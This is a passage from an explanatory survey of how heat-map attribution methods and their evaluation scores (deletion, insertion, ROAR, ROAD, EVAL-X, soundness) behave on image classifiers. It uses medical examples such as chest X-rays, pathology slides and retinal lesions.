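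The association requirement also has difficulties, because it applies to single features while masks select regions. The strip fails the requirement, but a region that contains both the strip and the lung passes with 1 full bit. If the label followed the rule of Model 4, each of the three regions would fail on its own, although together they would determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time, and leave interactions to future work.

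The requirement also does not exclude shortcuts. At the first hospital, the printed letter is as strongly associated with pneumonia as the opacity is, so the letter meets the requirement. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient, and accept that distinguishing a shortcut from a real sign takes knowledge of how the data arose.

### What each view is good for in medicine

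The 2013 paper contrasts two medical tasks. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain produce a function. If the surgeon relied on a classifier's weights, a suppressor could lead them to cut in the wrong place. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals only needs to read them accurately, so a channel that cancels the heartbeat signal is useful. The association requirement suits the surgeon's task and the search for new signs of a disease.

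An explanation of what the model uses is better for predicting when the model will fail. Suppose that the second hospital crops its X-rays and fills the margin with values that have the same three levels but are unrelated to the exposure. The model then subtracts the wrong number, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. A map that left out the strip because the strip contains no information about the disease would not reveal this vulnerability.

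Removing a region and testing its association with the disease therefore answer separate questions, and the answers can be combined:

| | Associated with the disease | Not associated with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Removal changes the output | Real sign or shortcut | Suppressor, or an artifact of the edit |
| Removal does not change the output | Sign that the model ignores, or redundant sign | Probably irrelevant |

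A developer may want to retrain a model that relies on a shortcut, such as a printed letter. Retraining a model to ignore a suppressor, such as the strip, would make it worse unless the strip is likely to change. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note that a model can also put weight on an attribute such as sex or race to remove its influence from other features, so a large weight alone does not show discrimination.

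### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The suppressor examples prove that methods can credit uninformative features, but they don't prove that credit has little to do with information in practice. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training convolutional networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and in the third version, no photographs had it. The table gives the AUC of each kind of network on each kind of test image.

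| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned to rely on the watermark, since they did much worse once it no longer indicated the class. If attribution follows information about the class, these networks' maps should assign far more importance to the watermark than the balanced networks' maps do.

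Clark and colleagues divided the average credit in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$ of 0.45 to 0.67), depending on the attribution method. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained at most 3%. The watermark got the most credit in networks trained on images without watermarks.

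They conclude that credit mainly follows salience, meaning brightness and strong contrast. A simple edge-detection filter, with no access to any network, also highlighted the watermark. In a second study, with animals and vehicles, most methods similarly gave lightness more credit in brighter images, whether or not lightness had indicated the class during training.

This is strong evidence against using these maps to find what is informative about the class. The evidence that they misrepresented what the networks responded to is weaker. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean images and 0.871 when half of the images had a watermark, so the watermark disturbed their outputs and some credit for it was justified. The balanced networks did equally well with and without the watermark, but they could have done so either by ignoring it or by using it as a suppressor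 and subtracting it. A direct check would compare the watermark's credit in each map with the change in output when the watermark is removed.

One experiment does suggest a fault in the methods themselves. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that darker pixels had larger values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. Integrated gradients probably did this because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, often zero, which favours pixels with large values.

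### Whether removal masks have the same bias

Clark and colleagues tested deconvolution (a method that projects activity back to the pixels), integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two variants of LRP, all of which pass a signal back through the network. They did not test optimised deletion or preservation masks, so the study's $R^2$ values do not apply to those masks.

Masks may do better. A deletion mask incurs an area penalty for each pixel it removes, so if removing the watermark leaves the output unchanged, the penalty should keep the watermark off the map, however bright it is. The SEAMS masks also depended on what the network had learned, since they changed greatly when its weights were random. However, randomising all the weights is a far larger change than switching from confounded to balanced training.

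Masks could still favour salient features because of what the search puts in place of the removed regions. Blur keeps coarse shapes, so a search that uses it can erase a sharp watermark but leave an enlarged heart almost unchanged, which means the heart is hardly tested. Even a perfect removal method would still assign importance to suppressors, because removing them changes the output. Running deletion and preservation searches on Clark and colleagues' three kinds of network would show how large these effects are.

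### Brain scans with known lesions

Nobody knows for certain which pixels in an ordinary medical image are informative about the disease. Researchers can get around this by adding the evidence themselves. Haufe and colleagues (2026) mention a benchmark made by adding synthetic lesions to structural MRI scans of the brain. Its creators used it to study how pre-training a lesion classifier affects the quality of the explanations.

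Such a benchmark avoids the errors of human annotation, but Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that simply marks salient structures would also score well. They recommend lesions that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings. They also cite 2025 work by Siegel and colleagues on how the statistical differences between brain scans and everyday photographs affect attribution methods.

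Known lesions also provide ground truth about the label but not about what the network uses, which might be only a lesion's rim. With synthetic lesions, the original scan is available, so the original tissue can be restored under the rim, the centre or the whole lesion. This would show which part the prediction depends on, without a grey patch or generated fill affecting the result.

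## How evaluation scores favour one kind of region

Researchers usually evaluate heat maps on images for which the correct map is unknown, so they need a score that doesn't require one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most common such scores, insertion and deletion, as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes drawn by people.

### Insertion and deletion scores

The deletion score is the area under a curve that plots the class probability against the share of pixels blacked out. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve, plotted against the share of pixels restored to a blurred copy of the image. As in the I-GOS tests, a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

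The two scores also use different replacements. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion because an oval region on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. They used black pixels for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. A good insertion score is therefore evidence that a region is sufficient when the rest of the image is blurred. A good deletion score is evidence that a region is necessary when its pixels are replaced with black, so the score is open to missingness bias.

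An image with five patches, A to E, can show which regions each evaluation score favours. Suppose a network's output is 0.9 if A or B is present and 0.1 otherwise. A preservation method might credit only A and happen to rank B last. Removing the patches in the order A, C, D, E, B keeps the output at 0.9 until the last step, when it drops to 0.1. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is (4 × 0.9 + 0.5)/5 = 0.82. Adding the patches to a blank image in the same order raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9 at the first step, which also gives an area of 0.82. The table compares this order with two others and adds a second network whose output is high only if both A and B are present. Every case uses the same grey fill.

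| Order of patches | A or B: insertion | A or B: deletion | A and B: insertion | A and B: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E, B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| C, D, E, A, B | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

When either cue is enough, the map that highlights only A already has the best possible insertion score. Highlighting B as well leaves that score unchanged but improves the deletion score from 0.82 to 0.34. The one-cue map's deletion score is no better than that of a map that ranks both cues last. When the network needs both cues, the one-cue map has the best possible deletion score, and only the insertion score shows that a cue is missing.

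Ties in credit also affect the score. If the one-cue map gives B, C, D and E the same credit and the software orders them at random, its deletion score for the first network averages 0.58 but can range from 0.34 to 0.82.

Each score therefore favours the method that optimises it. The low deletion scores of Inverse IBA and the high class probabilities that SEAMS preserved partly reflect what each method searches for. Reporting both scores is better, since only the map that marks both cues does best in all four columns. But a map can get the best possible value on both scores and still be incomplete. If the network needs A together with either B or C, a map that ranks A and B first and C last achieves this, although C is informative.

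RISE runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and credits each pixel with the average score of the copies in which that pixel is visible. If every patch has an even chance of being visible, A and B each get 0.9 from the first network and the other patches get 0.7. From the second network, A and B each get 0.5 and the others get 0.3. RISE therefore ranks both cues first for both networks, whereas a sliding patch gives all five patches zero credit when either cue is enough. On everyday photographs and ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding patch. Redundancy may explain some of that gap, but so may the large size of the sliding patch, which was 64 × 64 pixels.

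The shape of a map also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE did well on insertion while its own method did well on deletion. It prefers the deletion score because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black image. This argument is reasonable for the early part of the curve, but by the end of a deletion run the image is as empty as at the start of an insertion run.

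### Removing pixels and retraining

A network's accuracy can collapse on altered images even when they still contain plenty of evidence of what they show. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for networks trained and tested on intact ones.

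They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A map scores better when removing its highest-ranked pixels lowers accuracy more. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Two methods that use noisy copies of the image did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients across the copies, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but this separated the methods poorly, which is unsurprising because a random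 tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.5% accuracy.

ROAR measures what information is left in the dataset, which can differ from what the original network used. One example is the network that predicts pneumonia from a printed letter and ignores the lungs. At the first hospital, the letter and the lung opacity each give the right answer for 90% of patients. A correct map marks the corner with the letter. If someone blanks that corner in every image and retrains, the new network learns to use the opacity and is still right 90% of the time, so the correct map scores as if it were worthless. Blanking both the letter and the opacity would lower accuracy to 50%, so a map that marks both would get the best score, although the original network never used the opacity. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more an indicator of key features in the dataset than a measurement of a particular model.

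Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They suggest looking for a sudden drop as the share of removed pixels grows.

Their case for retraining includes a simulation with 16 features, only four of which are informative about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12, or 75% of the features, and began removing the informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

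But the formula for their data points to another explanation. All 16 features share a noise term about ten times as strong as the signal, so the best linear model gives weight to the uninformative features, which act as suppressors, to cancel the noise. Both accuracy results are correct, the one without retraining as a result about the model and the one with retraining as a result about the data. Accuracy fell without retraining because the model did depend on the suppressors, and it recovered with retraining because a new model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

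Smoothness can also change a ROAR result. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on small photographs and found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, the difference nearly disappeared, probably because, as in the SEAMS comparison, scattered holes are easier to fill in than large ones. Extremal perturbations is a preservation method, so its good result on a removal test suggests that these photographs contained little separate redundant evidence, or that the smoothness of its masks made up for any it missed.

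### When the outline gives the answer away

Filling removed pixels with one colour leaves the outline of the mask in the image, and a retrained network can learn from that outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information that an altered image $x'$ carries about the class $C$ into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C|M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C|x'),$$

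where $M$ is the mask. The first term is the information in the remaining pixels for someone who already knows the mask. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is whatever the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image.

Their example is a task in which the class is the side of the image that contains an object, left or right. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves only background, so the first term is zero. The mask reveals the side, so the second term is 1 bit. If the fill is plain grey, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the third term is zero. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for a retrained network to be right every time. ROAR would then give its worst score to a map that marked all of the evidence. With an invisible fill, the altered image would not reveal the mask, so learning the mask would add 1 bit of information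 about the class. The third term would then be 1 bit, the total would be zero, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

The effect is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

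ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the mask harder to detect. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't identify filled pixels by their exact fit to this average.

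With this fill, methods ranked similarly whether or not the networks were retrained. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and it also answers the objection that retraining tests a different network.

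Rong and colleagues present a second kind of agreement as an advantage of ROAD: methods rank more similarly whether the most relevant or the least relevant pixels are removed first. Across eight methods, the two rankings had no correlation when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, and a correlation of about 0.6 with ROAD. But full agreement is the wrong goal when evidence is redundant. Removing the most relevant pixels first is a deletion test, while removing the least relevant first preserves the important ones for as long as possible. In the five-patch example, a map that highlights only one of two interchangeable cues should do badly on the first test and well on the second, however good the fill is. Rong and colleagues also note that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a method may be better at one task than at the other.

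### Selections that encode the prediction

The position of a selected region can also reveal the class, as it probably did for the pixels chosen by SIS. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole image and chooses a few pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. In one test on handwritten digits, the selector could keep only one pixel per image, and the predictor was still right 96% of the time.

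A single pixel gives very little information about which digit an image shows, but the selector can itself classify the image and use the pixel's position as a code for the answer. The heat map then transmits the prediction without explaining it. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, training with a penalty on the number of selected pixels leads to a selection of at most one pixel.

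Their second proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan might best predict a patient's risk of death when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray when it is normal. The selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant scan and pass on only that scan. The choice of scan reveals the troponin result to the predictor, so the explanation omits troponin even though it determined which scan was relevant.

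ROAR doesn't solve this problem, because a network retrained on the selections can learn the code. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains the evaluating network on random selections instead. Each pixel has an even chance of being kept, whatever the image shows, so the positions of the kept pixels carry no information about the class during training. If the evaluator receives one pixel from a digit, it can use only that pixel's value at that position, and it should classify the digit poorly.

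Training the evaluator on random selections removes the position code, but a selector can still choose evidence that agrees with its answer. Suppose a patient's X-ray at the first hospital has an opacity but no letter. Each feature is 90% reliable and they point in opposite directions, so the chance of pneumonia is 50%. If the model predicts pneumonia, the selector can keep only the opacity, and the evaluator will give that answer a 90% chance. If the model predicts that the patient is healthy, the selector can keep only the empty corner and again get 90%. Both probabilities are correct for the evidence kept, but either explanation makes the case look much clearer than it is. EVAL-X is also a preservation test, so it does not penalise a map that omits the second of two redundant opacities.

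### Explaining the wrong label

If a method can find a convincing region for a label the network rejected, its region for the correct label is weak evidence. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, turned this into a test by borrowing two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one.

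Let $f$ be the probability that the network gives to a label for the whole image, and let $g$ be the insertion score, on a grey canvas, of the map made for that label. Apart from lower limits that stop tiny probabilities from dominating, the two measures are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g}{f},\,1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f}{g},\,1\right).$$

Each measure is at most 1, and higher is better. A map scores well on these measures by keeping $g$ close to $f$, whereas it scores well on ordinary insertion by making $g$ as high as possible. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all the labels.

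In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". The mask for "bird" had an insertion score of about 0.90, so its completeness was about 0.9. They then searched for a mask that would make the same photograph look like a frog, and found one that scored 0.71 for "frog". Replacing the frog probability with a lower limit of 0.1 gives this mask a soundness of 0.1/0.71 = 0.14. The network therefore gave a high frog score to parts of a bird photograph on a grey canvas, even though the search penalised rough masks.

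Gupta and colleagues found that smoothness penalties and coarse masks nevertheless improve soundness. This supports the usual argument that they limit artifacts, without relying on opinions of how the mask looks. Their own search also fills the removed area with pixels from a random photograph, which makes it harder to create a new object from the outline.

But the soundness test can give a low score to a correct region. In another photograph from Gupta and colleagues, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The two labels compete, so a mask that shows only the computer might have an insertion score of 0.65 for "desktop computer". Its soundness would then be 0.13/0.65 = 0.2, even though the mask shows a real computer. The definitions cover only networks that choose one category, and they leave networks with several independent outputs, such as those for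 chest X-rays, to future work.

The test also does not detect when a map omits redundant evidence. In the five-patch image where either A or B is enough, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.82 whether the map includes one cue or both, so the two maps have the same completeness (0.91) and soundness (1) for that label.

### Two patches that are each sufficient

Testing whether a method misses redundant evidence requires images known to contain it. Khakzar and colleagues made such images in 2022 by placing two interchangeable patches on a background of noise. The middle column of the table gives the correlation, across images, between the credit a method assigns to one patch and the credit it assigns to the other.

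In a companion test, the second patch had no effect on the class in question, whether or not the first patch was present. The last column of the table shows the average credit each method assigned to this irrelevant patch over 1,000 images.

| Method | Correlation between two sufficient patches (higher is better) | Credit to an irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
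| Gradients | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP, a fast estimate of Shapley values | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal perturbations | −0.680 | 0.047 |

The two preservation methods, IBA and extremal perturbations, have negative correlations, as expected from their objectives, and give little credit to the irrelevant patch. Guided backpropagation ranks first in the middle column, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against counting this as a success because the method also credits irrelevant patches. Grad-CAM is the only method in the table with both a positive correlation and little credit for the irrelevant patch.

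The correlation is an imperfect measure of equal credit. A method that always gave the first patch twice as much credit as the second would score 1. A method that divided a fixed total between the patches would score −1, even if the split varied only between 49:51 and 51:49, because any extra credit for one patch would be taken from the other. Extremal perturbations fix the area of the mask, so part of their −0.680 may come from this constraint, although the method does mark mainly one patch in the published examples. The average ratio of the smaller credit to the larger would measure equal treatment more directly.

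In a further experiment connecting redundancy with soundness, Khakzar and colleagues placed one patch on the noise and used each method to explain both the class the patch supported and a class it did not affect. Only Grad-CAM clearly moved credit away from the patch for the second class. Extremal perturbations largely avoided irrelevant patches when a relevant one was also present, but marked the same patch for both classes when the image contained only one.

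### Tumour cells on microscope slides

Redundancy is common in pathology because one slide can contain thousands of similar tumour cells. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025) explained the predictions of a vision transformer that detects the spread of breast cancer to the lymph nodes. The table gives the methods' average scores per slide. Attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights over its layers, and ViT-Shapley trains a second network to estimate Shapley values.

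| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.983 | 0.229 |
| ViT-Shapley | 0.974 | 0.187 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.856 | 0.646 |
| Attention rollout | 0.856 | 0.441 |
| Random order | 0.774 | 0.769 |

RISE came first on insertion and ViT-Shapley on deletion, so the ranking depends on the score. Neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared whole slides. Both were significant when they compared the small image patches cut from the slides, but patches from the same slide are not independent.

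Integrated gradients and attention rollout had the same insertion score, but integrated gradients did much worse on deletion. A pathologist who looked at the maps found that integrated gradients focused on a subset of the tumour cells. As in the five-patch example, a few cells are enough to restore the prediction, but removing them leaves others that still support it. Attention rollout scored better on deletion even though its maps also contained obvious background artifacts.

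Rahnfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on one tumour cell but use another once the first is removed. The prediction then stays the same, and a map that correctly marked the first cell looks wrong. They also note that removal-based methods have an advantage because the scores measure importance by removal too. They recommend combining the scores with an expert's assessment.

### Lesions in the retina

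In a study of diabetic eye disease, the attention maps that missed more of the lesions sometimes got better insertion scores. Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, trained networks to detect four kinds of lesion in photographs of the retina, with a separate attention map for each kind. They trained one version with an extra penalty that pulls each map towards lesions outlined by experts, and one without it.

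The table shows the three cases in which the version without the penalty had the higher insertion score. DDR and TJDR are collections of retinal photographs, and hard exudates are bright deposits left by leakage from damaged vessels. In each cell, the first number is for the version with the penalty. The last column shows how much of the lesion area was among the first 10% of pixels restored.

| Lesion | Insertion | Deletion | Lesion area restored first |
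|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages, DDR | 0.890 / 0.908 | 0.540 / 0.707 | 82% / 59% |
| Hard exudates, DDR | 0.859 / 0.878 | 0.603 / 0.666 | 94% / 81% |
| Hard exudates, TJDR | 0.792 / 0.822 | 0.625 / 0.734 | 88% / 62% |

Without the penalty, up to 24% of the first restored pixels fell on the black area outside the retina. The differences in deletion scores were significant by the study's standard, but the differences in insertion scores were small and not significant.

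This is partly because blurring leaves much of a bright exudate visible, and the version without the penalty already gave the blurred starting images a higher probability. After Alghamdi and colleagues subtracted this initial probability, the version with the penalty did better for hard exudates on both collections, but still not for haemorrhages on DDR. Insertion scores from two networks are therefore hard to compare unless the initial probability is also reported.

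The maps also come from two different networks, so they need not agree. Each position in a transformer can gather information from the whole image, and the version without the penalty may have used some evidence from positions outside the lesions. Removing the pixels there affected the prediction less, probably because the lesions were still visible.

### Overlap with expert marks

Overlap with experts' outlines depends heavily on the measure. Alghamdi and colleagues' maps for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, scored 0.952 on DDR for ranking lesion pixels above the rest of the retina, where chance is 0.5, but their pixel-by-pixel average precision was only 0.015. A microaneurysm is about five pixels wide and each cell of the map covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can show roughly where the lesion is but not its outline.

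Measures of overlap also differ in how they treat redundant signs. Suppose that an expert outlines two equal opacities on a chest X-ray, one in each lung, and a map marks exactly one of them. The map counts as correct in the pointing game, which checks only whether its strongest point falls inside an outlined area. Its IoU is only 0.5, because it covers half of the outlined area. A preservation map that marks one sign can therefore do well in the pointing game but get a lower IoU than a map that marks both. The map that marks both gets the higher IoU even if the network uses only the left lung, in which case that map is wrong about the network.

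The experts' marks can also be wrong. Alghamdi and colleagues cite an independent review of one public collection that increased the outlined area of hard exudates by about half. Even after that correction, agreement between experts was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also cite a study in which ordinary colour photographs showed only about 4% of the microaneurysms visible with an injected dye. An area that a map marks outside the outlines may therefore be a real lesion that nobody could see in the photograph.

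High overlap shows that a map leads a doctor to areas that experts consider diseased. This is useful for finding lesions, which is what Alghamdi and colleagues intend their maps to do. But high overlap can't establish that the network used those areas, particularly for maps trained to match the outlines. Low overlap is hard to interpret unless someone first confirms, by editing the outlined areas, that the network depends on them, as Xiong and colleagues did for chest X-rays.
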